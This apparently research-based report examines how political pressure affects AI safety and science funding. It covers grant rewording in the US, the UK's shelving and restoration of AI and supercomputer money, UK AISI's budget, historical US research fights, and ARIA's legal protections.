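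Public opinion probably doesn't divide neatly by party either. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) cites a poll in which 79% of Americans considered AI safety more important than having the most advanced models. The article gives no results by party, but if Americans lean towards the two parties in roughly equal numbers, a total of 79% requires at least 58% of each side to agree. The article also omits the sample and the exact question, and respondents may have been thinking of fraud or lost jobs. People can also want safe AI without wanting the government to pay for alignment research.

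The parties could still divide over safety, most likely through arguments about regulation. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, with penalties like those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. If voters associate safety research mainly with proposals like this, Republicans who support testing may find it harder to defend.

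### How much wording has changed

Several studies have measured rewording in grants, though none tracks AI safety terms. The BMJ Group describes one that covered 17,701 new NIH awards. Between January 2024 and June 2025, the frequency of words about diversity and other politically sensitive subjects fell by 25%. The researchers also compared the 2024 and 2025 versions of 1,967 grants and found that these words disappeared ten times as often as ordinary words.

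The second comparison is more useful because changes within one grant point to editing, while a lower rate among new awards could just mean that NIH had chosen different projects. NIH had asked for such editing in March 2025, when it told its officials to have "DEI language" removed from projects that did not support DEI activities.

Xie and colleagues followed 5,461 continuing NIH grants whose summaries contained at least one of the 235 listed terms in 2024. A year later, 39.7% of the summaries no longer contained any, compared with 0.08% in the previous year. Grants that NIH renewed more than 90 days late lost all their listed terms about twice as often as those it renewed on time. This is consistent with officials delaying funding while they negotiated the text, but the data do not show who made the edits.

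The editors usually distinguished between incidental and disputed uses of a listed word. They removed the word from 2.4% of the summaries that used it only incidentally, as in "a minority of cells", and from 40.6% of those that used it in the disputed sense. The cancelled grant on leaf diversity suggests that automatic searches are worse at telling these uses apart.

The wording of NSF awards changed too. DeepAudit, a non-profit that uses AI to analyse research, found DEI terms in 34% of NSF awards in 2022 and 9% in 2025, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001*. The conservative newspaper presents this as a success for Trump, but DeepAudit's director of technology said applicants might be describing the same research in different words. He planned to follow individual scientists to find out. Published work has changed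 more slowly. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* estimates that papers on DEI in software engineering fell by about 10% in 2025.

Some researchers seem to censor themselves without a funder asking them to. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) examined 28,081 economics working papers, which economists post before journal review. They compared authors at American universities that rely heavily on federal research money with authors at universities that rely on it less. After early 2025, authors at the more reliant universities became 2.5 percentage points less likely, relative to the others, to use a flagged word when writing about gender, race or the environment.

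The decline also appeared in papers that didn't acknowledge federal funding, and the government doesn't approve working papers, so Rohner and colleagues suspect self-censorship. About half of the decline came from papers whose main question was about one of these topics, which suggests that some economists changed their subject and not just their vocabulary. The evidence is not strong, because when Rohner and colleagues classified authors by their own university instead of their whole team's, the effect was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

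The grant studies all miss proposals that researchers withdrew or never submitted, because these leave no abstract to compare. NSF's answers to applicants' questions cover whether they may withdraw a proposal that no longer matches the agency's priorities.

### What new words protect, and what they hide

Rewording often helps research keep its funding. The minority health projects that Xie and colleagues followed kept their money after their summaries changed, and UK AISI's alignment research grew after ministers replaced "safety" with "security". The NSF tried something similar in 2019, when it split its political science programme in two and called one half Security and Preparedness. Cruz's staff put "rebranded" in quotation marks but still credited the new programmes with clearer objectives.

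Rewording protects some research better than others. Xie and colleagues found that NIH terminated grants that named sexual and gender minorities far more often than other grants with a similar number of listed terms. A new abstract does not help much when officials object to the subject itself. Most AI safety research is in a better position, because an administration that dislikes the phrase "AI safety" still wants to know whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

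Rewording grant summaries makes the public record less reliable. NIH uses software to sort grants into categories, then reports to Congress how much it spent on each. Among continuing projects in the minority health research category, 99.4% stayed there if their summaries had not changed, but only 15.7% stayed if their summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group. NIH's reported spending on the category fell from $2.61 billion to $1.94 billion in a year. Among the grants that Xie and colleagues could trace, about a fifth of the net fall came from projects that were still running but whose summaries no longer named such a group.

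A member of Congress who saw only the total would overestimate how much research had stopped. The same mistake is possible with AI safety spending, because a search for "safety" misses work that continues under other names. Supporters might then ask for money to replace work that never ended, and opponents might conclude that the field no longer needs funding.

New wording can also change the research. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 NIH projects that had stopped naming a minority group. In 49 of them, the edit had altered a stated aim or another substantive part of the study. It is less certain whether the scientists then did different work. Of 45 linked clinical trials that had named the group in their rules for choosing patients, seven later dropped it. The rate was higher than for projects with unchanged summaries, but the numbers are too small to be conclusive.

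In AI, the main danger is that a reviewer will take "security" literally and ask who the attacker is. A study of whether a model learns to deceive its users during ordinary training has no attacker, and researchers who added one to win the grant would be studying a different problem. "Reliability" suits research on how often a system fails, but a model that deceives people consistently is, in a sense, reliable. "Standards" favours methods that are ready for companies to adopt over questions that nobody yet knows how to answer.

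### "Super Intelligence"

Trump's order of 29 September 2026 made "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the official name for AI. It also forbids federal agencies, as far as the law permits, to "acknowledge" the older terms. According to Tom's Hardware, Trump argued that the new name better reflects what the technology can do and called the old one "a fake word".

Scientists already use "superintelligence" differently, to mean a system that surpasses people at every intellectual task. Some safety research is about whether humans could control such a system. Under the government's new vocabulary, a call for work on "super intelligence safety" could mean that research or a test of an ordinary chatbot, and applicants would have to guess which. Sanders and Casar's bill now sounds like a ban on all AI when read in the government's terms.

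The order also makes spending harder to track. It applies to the executive branch but not to Congress, so a law may provide money for "AI" that an agency then reports as "SI". Anyone comparing spending before and after September 2026 will have to search for both terms.

Researchers who copy the new term into their proposals also take a small risk. According to DeepAudit, the word "Latinx" appeared in no NSF grants before 2018, spread quickly for three years and had almost vanished by 2025. "SI" could disappear just as fast if the next president revokes the order, and a keyword search would easily find the grants that used it.

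## British reversals since 2024

About a month after Labour won the British general election of July 2024, it shelved £1.3 billion that the Conservatives had promised for AI and computing. Within a year it had promised more than that for the same purposes. UK AISI, founded under the Conservatives, kept its funding throughout and later got an increase.

### The promises that Labour shelved

BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reported that £800 million of the shelved money was for an "exascale" supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, which could do at least a billion billion calculations a second. The other £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, a network of powerful computers for AI research. The Conservatives had announced both sums less than a year earlier, and the university had already spent £31 million on a building for the supercomputer.

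Neither project was a safety programme. Edinburgh's computer was meant for many sciences, including climate research and drug discovery. The AI Research Resource matters more to AI safety because university researchers who examine large models need many specialised chips and can rarely afford their own. Coveney and Highfield (2024) wrote in *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing* that most British researchers depended on relatively few such chips.

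Labour cancelled the planned expansion of the AI Research Resource but not the existing scheme. According to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*, the government said that a separate £300 million in funding was already in place and would continue.

### Was the money ever there?

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the Conservatives had promised the £1.3 billion without putting it in the department's budget. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, defended the decision before the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in November 2024. He complained that prime ministers and chancellors had announced large programmes without allocating "a single penny" to his department (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024).

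Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) reports that he told the same hearing that the supercomputer "did not exist in the first place". He said nobody had been able to produce a departmental document confirming the funding. He saw three choices: cut other parts of his budget, ask the Treasury for money it did not have, or act as though the project was going ahead.

Andrew Griffith, his Conservative counterpart, replied that officials had told ministers before the election that the department would probably underspend that year. In The Independent's *Government cuts £1.3bn of UK tech and AI funding*, he also argued that the Conservatives had raised public research spending to a record £20 billion, benefiting both AI and the supercomputer.

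Kyle and Griffith could both be right. A department can finish one year with money left over and still have no budget for a machine that takes several years to build. The £1.3 billion equalled about 9% of the department's planned spending for 2024–25, and Griffith did not say how large the underspend was. Total research funding could also be at a record level without any of it being reserved for Edinburgh. Coveney and Highfield, who wanted Britain to have an exascale machine, nevertheless agreed with Kyle that the plans were underfunded.

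Kyle's account is less convincing on why Labour didn't fund the project itself. In its October 2024 Budget, the government raised the department's research spending by 8.5% after inflation. It could have put some of that towards Edinburgh but had other priorities, including paying to belong to Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme.

A British minister's announcement can thus resemble an American authorization without an appropriation. An American university, however, can look up both laws to see whether Congress has provided the money. The University of Edinburgh put up a building relying on an announcement, and its head had to seek an urgent meeting with Kyle to find out what would happen next.

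### The money returns

Shortly before the cancellations became public, the government asked Matt Clifford, who helped organise the Bletchley summit, to write a plan for AI. His AI Opportunities Action Plan came out in January 2025. Most of the money followed in June, when Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced an extra £1 billion to increase Britain's AI computing power twentyfold. Two days later, Chancellor Rachel Reeves confirmed up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh (UK government, *Scotland to host UK's national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*).

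In its June 2025 spending review, the UK government provided just over £2 billion to carry out the action plan. This included up to £500 million to support British AI companies, £240 million for UK AISI and £48 million for training. That leaves about £1.2 billion, so Starmer's £1 billion for computing is probably part of the £2 billion. The Edinburgh money is separate.

The revival was not part of a general rise in science spending. Times Higher Education's *Chancellor restores £750 million fund for Edinburgh supercomputer* (2025) reported that research groups considered the overall spending plans "broadly flat in real terms".

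The budget for Edinburgh's new supercomputer is capped at £50 million less than the one Labour shelved, but the promised speed has hardly changed. The university had described the original machine as 50 times faster than any computer then in Britain. ITPro's *Construction of 'world-changing' national supercomputer begins at Edinburgh University* gives the same multiple for the new one, compared with ARCHER2, the existing national supercomputer. Yearly improvements in chips may explain why a smaller sum can buy a similar machine.

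### What the delay cost

No one appears to have published an estimate of what the delay cost. Ten months passed between the cancellation and the restoration, and building work began a year after that. EPCC, Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, began looking for a supplier in late July 2026. It expects to choose one in early 2027 and open the service in the first quarter of 2028 (EPCC, 2026).

The clearest loss is a gap in service of more than a year, because UK Research and Innovation decided to close ARCHER2 in November 2026, before the new machine arrives. Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, calls the decision inexplicable. If Labour had not cancelled the project in 2024, the new computer might have been ready early enough to avoid most of the gap. But UK Research and Innovation could also have avoided it by running ARCHER2 for longer, so the cancellation is only part of the cause.

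In a study cited by ITPro, the consultancy London Economics credits ARCHER2 with £4.2 billion in benefits to the British economy, or £8 for every £1 invested. Losing the machine for a year would cost less than its average annual benefit, because scientists can move some of their work to other machines and postpone some of the rest.

Parsons says the wait also gave researchers time to adapt their software to the kind of chips the new machine will have. Edinburgh's data centre already had a large enough electricity supply, installed in 2020, so the project did not have to start from scratch.

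The loss to AI safety is even harder to estimate, because the cancelled £500 million would have expanded a shared resource and nobody can tell which safety experiments would have run on it.

### UK AISI's budget

These reversals did not affect UK AISI. Labour spared it from the August 2024 cancellations and gave it £240 million in the spending review. Barker (2025), in *Spending Review*, reports that the £2 billion for the action plan, which includes the institute's money, covers the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. The institute's £240 million therefore averages £60 million a year.

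A column in Mint puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million, which is £6 million more than an even split of the £240 million over four years. The higher figure may reflect one particular year, since the money need not be divided evenly. It is also unclear how much of the £240 million was an increase, because the institute would have needed money to stay open anyway.

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an "additional £120 million" for the institute, which was definitely on top of its existing funding. The Treasury did not say how many years this would cover, but the AI Economics Institute's money in the same package was for three years. If UK AISI's money also covers three years, it adds £40 million a year and raises the institute's average annual funding to about £100 million.

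| Announced | Purpose | Amount | Period | Was it new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Edinburgh supercomputer | £800 million | – | Disputed; shelved in August 2024 |
| June 2025 | Edinburgh supercomputer | up to £750 million | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Replaced the shelved promise |
| June 2025 | AI computing | £1 billion | to 2030 | Yes, but larger than the shelved £500 million |
| June 2025 | UK AISI | £240 million | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Unclear how much was an increase |
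| October 2026 | UK AISI | £120 million | not stated | Yes |

Comparisons with the US centre vary because writers use different budgets and may not always convert the currency. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times its American counterpart's. But £66 million was worth about $88 million at the exchange rate in Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* (summer 2026). That is eight times the $11 million in NIST's accounts and nearly nine times the $10 million that most reports give. The lower ratio might come from dividing 66 by 11 without converting pounds to dollars, which gives exactly six, or from using an earlier year's budget.

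The ratio of British to US funding may soon change. If Congress grants the US centre the $27 million or $28 million that Trump requested, and UK AISI averages £100 million a year, it will have about five times as much as the US centre.

### Security and home-grown companies

The October 2026 package shows what the government now wants from AI spending. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, puts the whole package at more than £700 million. At least £415 million of that is for security:

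- £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab
- £120 million for UK AISI
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical computer systems
- £60 million for the first phase of a "National Cyber Shield"

Only about 29% of the £415 million, the share going to UK AISI, clearly pays for AI safety research, so describing the whole sum as AI safety spending would be an exaggeration. The other projects mostly use AI to defend against attacks and disease. The AI Biosecurity Lab, for instance, will use AI to detect biological threats, whereas UK AISI tests whether a model could help someone create one.

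The lab will also receive up to £200 million in credits to use OpenAI and Anthropic models, twice what the government is paying to set up the lab. The credits aren't cash, and the companies set the prices for using their models. The government is accepting large gifts from two companies whose models it also tests. The lab and UK AISI are separate bodies, which reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because ministers oversee both.

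Security had become urgent by then. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that organisations around the world shut down websites on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had also been involved in security incidents during testing earlier in the year.

The government's other main aim is to build up British AI companies, which it calls "sovereign AI". The spending review allotted up to £500 million to this, about twice what it gave UK AISI, and the October package added more. Part of the new money goes to a scheme for buying technology from young British companies. The scheme covers AI security and assurance, but its first two contracts were for other work. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), Arondite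 won £3.1 million to help the armed forces switch between AI models, and Doubleword won £2 million to make models cheaper to run. techUK points out that the government's plan for independent AI assurance still has no dedicated funding.

Universities depend more on UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which will spend £1.6 billion on AI between 2026 and 2030. Innovate UK's *UKRI AI strategy makes bold choices where UK can lead the world* describes this as UKRI's largest single area of investment. The money comes from the 2025 spending review, so the February 2026 strategy explained how UKRI would use it but added no more. "Responsible and trustworthy AI" is one of six priorities, and the strategy also mentions explainable AI, which overlaps with interpretability. Innovate UK does not say how much each priority will get.

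Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister using the same figure, £1.6 billion, for a different purpose in a House of Lords session in June. This sum is for sovereign AI, with £500 million for British companies and £1.1 billion for hardware. Anyone adding up British AI spending could easily mistake the two sums for one.

The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, came under more direct pressure. A 2025 ministerial answer, published by Parallel Parliament as *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, confirms that the technology secretary had proposed shifting the institute's work towards national security, defence and sovereignty. According to the answer, the institute is independent and was handling the change internally. An independent institute can refuse such a proposal, but refusing is risky if it needs the government's money.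 The change could help researchers who protect military AI from attack, but those who study fairness in public services would find it harder to show that their work belongs at the institute.

### A new prime minister breaks up the department

In July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister. Labour remained in power, but Burnham abolished UK AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet dated 22 July, says that responsibility for the institute, AI strategy and the use of AI in public services "will move" to the Cabinet Office, but gives no date.

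Responsibility for research funding moved to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. UK AISI and the main funder of university AI research therefore no longer answer to the same department. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, works in both departments and attends cabinet.

Supporters of the change argue that a powerful business secretary can win more money for science than the head of a small ministry could. UK AISI may benefit from being closer to the prime minister, though its position depends more on his interest in AI.

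Critics worry about disruption. Raconteur reports that Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Clifford called the decision "a big mistake". The Institute for Government, a research organisation, estimates that a new department costs at least £15 million up front and considerably more in lost productivity. Some in the industry expect the change to take up six months.

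UK AISI received the extra £120 million three months after the reorganisation, so its budget still grew. But the budget would not show whether experienced evaluators had left.

### Why evaluation was steadier than computing

Funding for UK AISI was steadier than funding for computing. It survived a change of governing party and a change of prime minister, while the Edinburgh project was cancelled after the change of party and restored ten months later. But ministers let the AI Research Resource keep the £300 million it already had and cancelled only the £500 million they called unfunded, so they were not simply favouring safety over computing. If the government's account of the budget is correct, the best explanation is that Labour kept funded commitments and dropped unfunded ones.

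Size probably mattered too. UK AISI's £60 million a year is about 0.4% of what the old department planned to spend in 2026–27, so closing it would have saved little. The Edinburgh machine was a single large purchase that ministers could put off before anyone had ordered the hardware.

UK AISI's focus on security may have helped it win the latest funding increase, which followed a year of alarming incidents. That focus cannot have been the main reason the institute survived in 2024, because Labour had not yet renamed it or narrowed its remit.

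UK AISI has yet to face a government that dislikes its work. The Conservatives founded it and Labour wanted to keep it, so its record is weak evidence of how well it would withstand real opposition. It is still part of a ministry, and ministers could change the later years of its budget in the next spending review, due in 2027.

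## What earlier political fights over research did to science

UK AISI has not yet worked under a government that dislikes its research, but scientists in other fields have. In the United States, politicians have restricted research on human embryonic stem cells, discouraged research on gun violence, tried to cut climate research and closed an office that advised Congress on technology. Stem cell research had largely recovered after six years. Substantial federal funding for gun research took more than two decades to return, and the technology office never reopened.

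### Embryonic stem cells

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, so scientists hope to use them to repair damaged tissue. They are controversial because scientists destroy a two- to four-day-old embryo to obtain them (Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick, *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research*, 2012).

As Furman, Murray and Stern recount in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Congress banned federal funding in 1995 for research that creates or destroys human embryos. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin used money from a biotechnology company when he first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. President Clinton's officials later concluded that the ban did not cover research on cells that someone else had extracted without federal money. In 2000 the NIH invited proposals for such research.

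In early 2001, George W. Bush's administration put grant proposals for human embryonic stem cell research on hold. In August, Bush allowed federal funding for research on cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory) that already existed, but not on new ones. He did not limit private or state funding. His policy allowed the first federal grants for this research, because the NIH had made none under Clinton. But mouse cells had contaminated most of the existing lines, so few were suitable for treating patients.

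Scientists who wanted to study newer lines had to raise private money and set up a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment. Some decided it was not worth the trouble. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said he was limiting his work in the field because it took time and resources away from other projects.

### Measuring the stem cell slump

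Furman and his co-authors estimated how much the policy reduced American research. They counted the papers that cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells each year, treating each citation as a piece of follow-up research. They then separated the citing papers by American authors from those by authors elsewhere.

Other countries were expanding their science anyway, so a fall in the American share could not by itself be blamed on Bush. To account for this, Furman and colleagues made the same count for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. That field also began with an American breakthrough in 1998, but no government had restricted it. If the American share fell further in stem cell research than in RNA interference research, they attributed the difference to the dispute over funding.

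| Period | American stem cell research, compared with what the RNA field would predict |
|---|---|
| 2001 | −51% |
| 2002–2003 | −59% |
| 2004–2007 | −29% |

By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant, but the recovery was uneven. The 25 leading research universities were about 33% below the expected level on average and recovered almost completely after 2003. Other American institutions were 46% below it and recovered only partly. Papers written entirely by Americans fell the most, while those with foreign co-authors fell only in 2001.

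Leading universities probably recovered faster because they could find other funding. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Universities that depended on the NIH did not have this option.

The figure for 2001 is harder to interpret. Bush announced his policy in August, and research in this field takes six months to a year to publish, so the policy can explain little of that year's shortfall. Uncertainty after the 2000 election may have discouraged scientists, or the decline may have begun for some other reason. Furman and colleagues also compared the field with research on adult and animal stem cells, and found a clear shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. They consider the comparison poor because many laboratories used both kinds of cell, but the result leaves open the possibility that something other than the policy was slowing American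 stem cell research in general.

### Who replaced the federal money

The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argued that Bush's limits had increased total funding by spurring states, companies and philanthropists to contribute. Private funding does seem to have roughly matched federal funding in the years after 2001. But no state paid for research projects until New Jersey did in December 2005, and by 2007 scientists had received only a small part of the money states had approved. American research had begun to recover in 2004, so state money cannot explain the start of the recovery.

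California's voters approved a stem cell institute in 2004, funded by state bonds. It came too late to prevent the slump, but it gave scientists a source of funding that no president controlled. Voters renewed it in 2020, long after the federal limits had ended.

President Obama lifted Bush's limits on funding for embryonic stem cell research in March 2009, and the NIH approved the first new cell lines that December. In August 2010 a federal judge halted the funding because he thought it probably violated a 1995 ban on funding research that destroys embryos. An appeals court let it resume the following month. Obama could reverse Bush's policy by executive order but could not repeal the ban, so scientists still faced the risk of another interruption.

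### Gun violence

In 1996 Congress restricted gun research through a single sentence in the federal spending bill. Representative Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican who also gave his name to the embryo ban, added it with the support of the National Rifle Association. It barred the use of money for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, to "advocate or promote gun control". According to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*, Congress also cut the agency's budget by exactly the amount it had been spending on firearm injury research.

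The sentence did not forbid research, but the agency acted as though it did. Its caution is understandable, because officials who approve a study of gun storage cannot know whether the results will support stricter laws, or whether a member of Congress will then call the study advocacy. The budget cut had shown them that the agency could lose funding as a result. By 2011 Congress had extended similar wording to the NIH.

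*Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* found that gun violence publications in the clinical, life and social sciences all began to fall in the late 1990s or early 2000s and kept falling for about a decade. The timing fits the Dickey Amendment but does not show how much of the decline the amendment caused.

Federal funding for firearm research never disappeared completely. *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* notes that the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, continued to fund work on firearms after 1996. Criminal justice research mostly examines deterrence and police investigations, while public health researchers focus more on preventing violence by changing people's surroundings. The amendment therefore affected which questions scientists could get money to study, as well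 as how much research they did.

After the Sandy Hook school shooting, Obama tried to end the confusion over whether the Dickey Amendment prohibited gun violence research. In January 2013 he issued a memorandum stating that it did not, and he told health agencies to fund such research. Little changed at first. *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* counts only three subsequent NIH studies explicitly about firearm injuries. Officials still needed money from Congress, and the president's reading of the law did not protect them if the research angered legislators.

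Congress voted new money for the subject in 2019. *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* reports that the CDC and the NIH awarded more than $150 million between 2020 and 2022, but it describes the data that researchers inherited as fragmented and useful only for narrow studies. New grants can pay for better future records but cannot recover information that nobody collected in the 2000s.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

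Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give its members expert analysis of complex scientific and technical subjects. Other countries copied the idea. After Republicans won control of both chambers in 1994, House Republicans called the office wasteful and hostile to their party, and Congress stopped funding the office in 1995.

Congress did not repeal the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office with an appropriation alone, but it has not done so. The Government Accountability Office has taken on some of the work. What Congress lost is difficult to measure, because the office wrote reports for legislators instead of running laboratories, and nobody can observe the decisions members would have made with better advice.

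The office's fate shows that establishing a research body by law does not guarantee its continued funding. Congress could likewise pass H.R. 9363, the bill to establish the US centre, and later stop funding the centre.

### When Congress rejects a cut

During his first term, Trump repeatedly proposed cuts to federal climate research, but Congress kept most of the funding. The proposals still led some scientists to remove the words "climate change" from their grant summaries.

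Congress's rejection of the president's budget has protected climate research less well since 2025 than it did before. *Early career researcher responses to 2025 United States federal science funding disruptions* lists climate science among the targets of that year's executive orders and budget request. Congress rejected most of the proposed cut to the NSF, but the agency still reduced its funding for non-polar geosciences, which includes climate research, by 22%.

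Medical research provides better evidence on this kind of damage. Trump asked Congress to cut the NIH's budget by 40% for 2026, but Congress passed a small increase, according to *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans’ lung health*. By then the administration had disrupted more than 380 clinical trials. Courts reversed many of the cancellations, but a trial may be impossible to salvage if patients miss months of treatment or tests. In *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups*, Oliveira, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted 2,291 terminated grants and $2.45 billion in withdrawn funding.

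*Critical Shortfall in NIH Support for Medical Physics Research* reports that members of a medical physics association received about as much NIH money in fiscal 2025 as in 2024, but 51% fewer new and competing renewal awards. The agency kept the total steady partly by extending existing grants late in the year, so scientists who already had grants were safer than those trying to start a laboratory.

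### What a late grant does to a laboratory

A gap in funding can disrupt a laboratory even when the agency eventually pays. In *Science, interrupted*, Tham (2023) studied NIH grants that normally last four or five years and were renewed. He called a grant "interrupted" if the new money arrived more than 30 days after the old grant expired. Using payment records from 31 universities, he compared laboratories with interrupted grants to those whose renewals arrived on time.

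Laboratories with only one such grant spent 52% less than the others over 16 months, and 96% less in the worst month. The gap opened about three months before the old grant expired, possibly because laboratories with an early promise of renewal had started to spend their new money. Interrupted laboratories caught up about nine months after the expiry date.

Most of the drop came from payments to staff. Some staff whose payments stopped may have kept a job at the university, for example by teaching. But a university administrator told Tham that it is generally harder to get internal funds for staff than for other costs. Laboratories with several grants kept their total spending steady by using one grant to cover a gap in another, although they too paid somewhat fewer people.

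Tham's estimates were too imprecise to show whether the interruptions reduced the number or influence of the laboratories' publications. The NIH may also have renewed the projects it considered strongest first, which would make a comparison of publications misleading. His results are therefore strong evidence of disruption inside laboratories but not of a loss to science as a whole. Cancelling a grant and restoring it a year later probably does more harm than the delays he measured, which fell within a single fiscal year.

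### Evidence from the cuts since 2025

Universities reacted to the recent cuts before Congress had decided anything. The University of Pennsylvania announced a hiring freeze on 10 March 2025, and the University of California had followed by 19 March. The NSF began its mass grant cancellations in April, and Congress settled the agency's 2026 budget the following January.

Surveys suggest that laboratories then lost staff, much as Tham's results would predict. Chemistry World's *US researchers are advising students not to enter academia* reports a Boston Globe survey of 367 Massachusetts scientists with NIH grants. One-third had laid off workers, and more than one in six had lost researchers to institutions abroad. These figures may be too high, because scientists who lost funding have more reason to answer a survey about cuts.

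Many scientists have not got their funding back. Healthcare Brew's *A year into funding cuts, where do NIH researchers stand?* (2026) reports a survey of nearly 1,000 NIH grant holders by the news outlet STAT. After the initial cuts, 35% had all their funding restored, 26% had some restored, and 27% had none restored. The loss can be permanent for someone near the end of a career. Sean Eddy, a 60-year-old computational biologist at Harvard, told Michigan Public (*Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science*, 2026) that the cuts had set his laboratory back by a decade. He would like a younger scientist to take it over, but Harvard has frozen hiring.

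The harm to early-career scientists may come later. In 2025 NASA was late with its yearly call for research proposals. *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain Survey Evidence from 2025-2026* (2026) surveyed early-career scientists. About 57% of respondents reported no effect on their current careers or gave a neutral answer, but 89% said that delayed funding had affected their future careers. A survey taken soon after a cut can therefore miss much of the cut's effect on a field, especially if students leave after finishing their degrees.

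The cuts may also change who does the research. Rebecca Fielding-Miller of the University of California, San Diego, led a survey of 941 scientists whose NIH grants the government had terminated. She told CIDRAP News (*NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest*) that those who cannot or will not switch topics may be pushed out, which would affect for decades what scientists study.

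The effect on discoveries will take years to see. In *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, Clancy describes how he and three other economists tried to estimate it from past grants. They used peer review scores to identify the lowest-ranked 40% of NIH grants from 1980 to 2007. Fourteen drugs approved this century have patents that directly acknowledge support from those grants, and more than half of the drugs they examined have patents citing research that the grants funded. This suggests that an agency would lose useful research even if it cut only the proposals that reviewers liked least, though the scientists might have found other money and the drugs might still have been developed.

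### How far the comparison with AI safety goes

AI research on fairness and misinformation is closest to gun research, because officials can avoid a disputed subject even when no law forbids it. The US centre is a small office like the Office of Technology Assessment, but its position is stronger for now because Trump wants to expand it and members of both parties support it.

Technical work on alignment and interpretability has most in common with stem cell research. In both fields, scientists can turn to companies, philanthropists and foreign partners when the federal government withdraws funding. If alignment research followed the same pattern as stem cell research, well-known groups at leading universities would recover within a few years, and groups elsewhere would take longer. The political threat is different, because Bush objected to a particular method of stem cell research, whereas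 no recent president has singled out alignment. A professor in that field is more likely to lose money because the NSF has cut its computing programmes or delayed its grants.

Companies could soften a loss of government funding for AI safety more than they did for stem cell research. An alignment researcher who loses a grant can often find a better-paid job in industry, where the research may continue with more computing power than a university could provide. But the university still loses a teacher, and the company can decide whether to publish the results.

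Company money is a poorer substitute for public funding in independent AI evaluation than private donations were in stem cell research. A donor who paid for stem cell research in 2004 had little reason to fear what scientists might find, while an AI company that pays for tests of its own model has a financial interest in the results. The company may run the tests honestly, but outsiders would have to trust its account of the results.

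Recovery time also matters more in AI. Stem cell researchers could resume much of their work after three bad years because the cells and the questions were still there. AI companies replace their leading models within months, so an evaluation team that closed for three years would miss several generations.

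## ARIA and research agencies kept at arm's length

One way to protect research from a change of government is to give the money to an agency that ministers cannot easily close or direct. Britain tried this with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the Conservatives modelled on DARPA, the US military's research agency. ARIA's £59 million programme on AI safety, Safeguarded AI, has about four times the funding that UK AISI's Alignment Project had at launch. ARIA has been through one change of governing party, and its budget grew. But its own staff cancelled a large part of Safeguarded AI in 2025.

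### What the law protects

Under section 8 of the UK's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, ministers may not dissolve ARIA by regulation until ten years after the Act passed, in February 2032. After that, a minister must consult ARIA and win a vote in both Houses of Parliament. The next general election is due by August 2029, so the government that wins it could not use this power until about halfway through a five-year term. That government could still ask Parliament to repeal the Act at any time, because no British Parliament can bind a later one, and with a large majority repeal might take only months.

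ARIA's programme directors design its programmes and choose which teams to fund. A minister may give ARIA orders, which it must obey, only if he or she "considers it necessary or expedient in the interests of national security". The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) by BEIS, then the business department, give the example of a minister telling ARIA to end a particular partnership. This power matters more for AI than for most sciences, because a minister who wanted to stop an advanced AI project could plausibly call it a security matter.

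The rules on appointments protect ARIA's managers better than its board. The minister appoints the chair and most of the non-executive members, and may remove them on any grounds the minister considers appropriate. Non-executive members must form a majority of the board. The chair appoints the chief executive and the other executives, and the minister can block or remove an executive only for reasons of national security. The White House removed the US centre's director after four days without alleging any scientific fault. A British minister could not lawfully do that to ARIA's chief executive without a security reason. But a chief executive's term can last five years at most, and a new government could replace the chair and wait for the new chair to choose a different chief executive.

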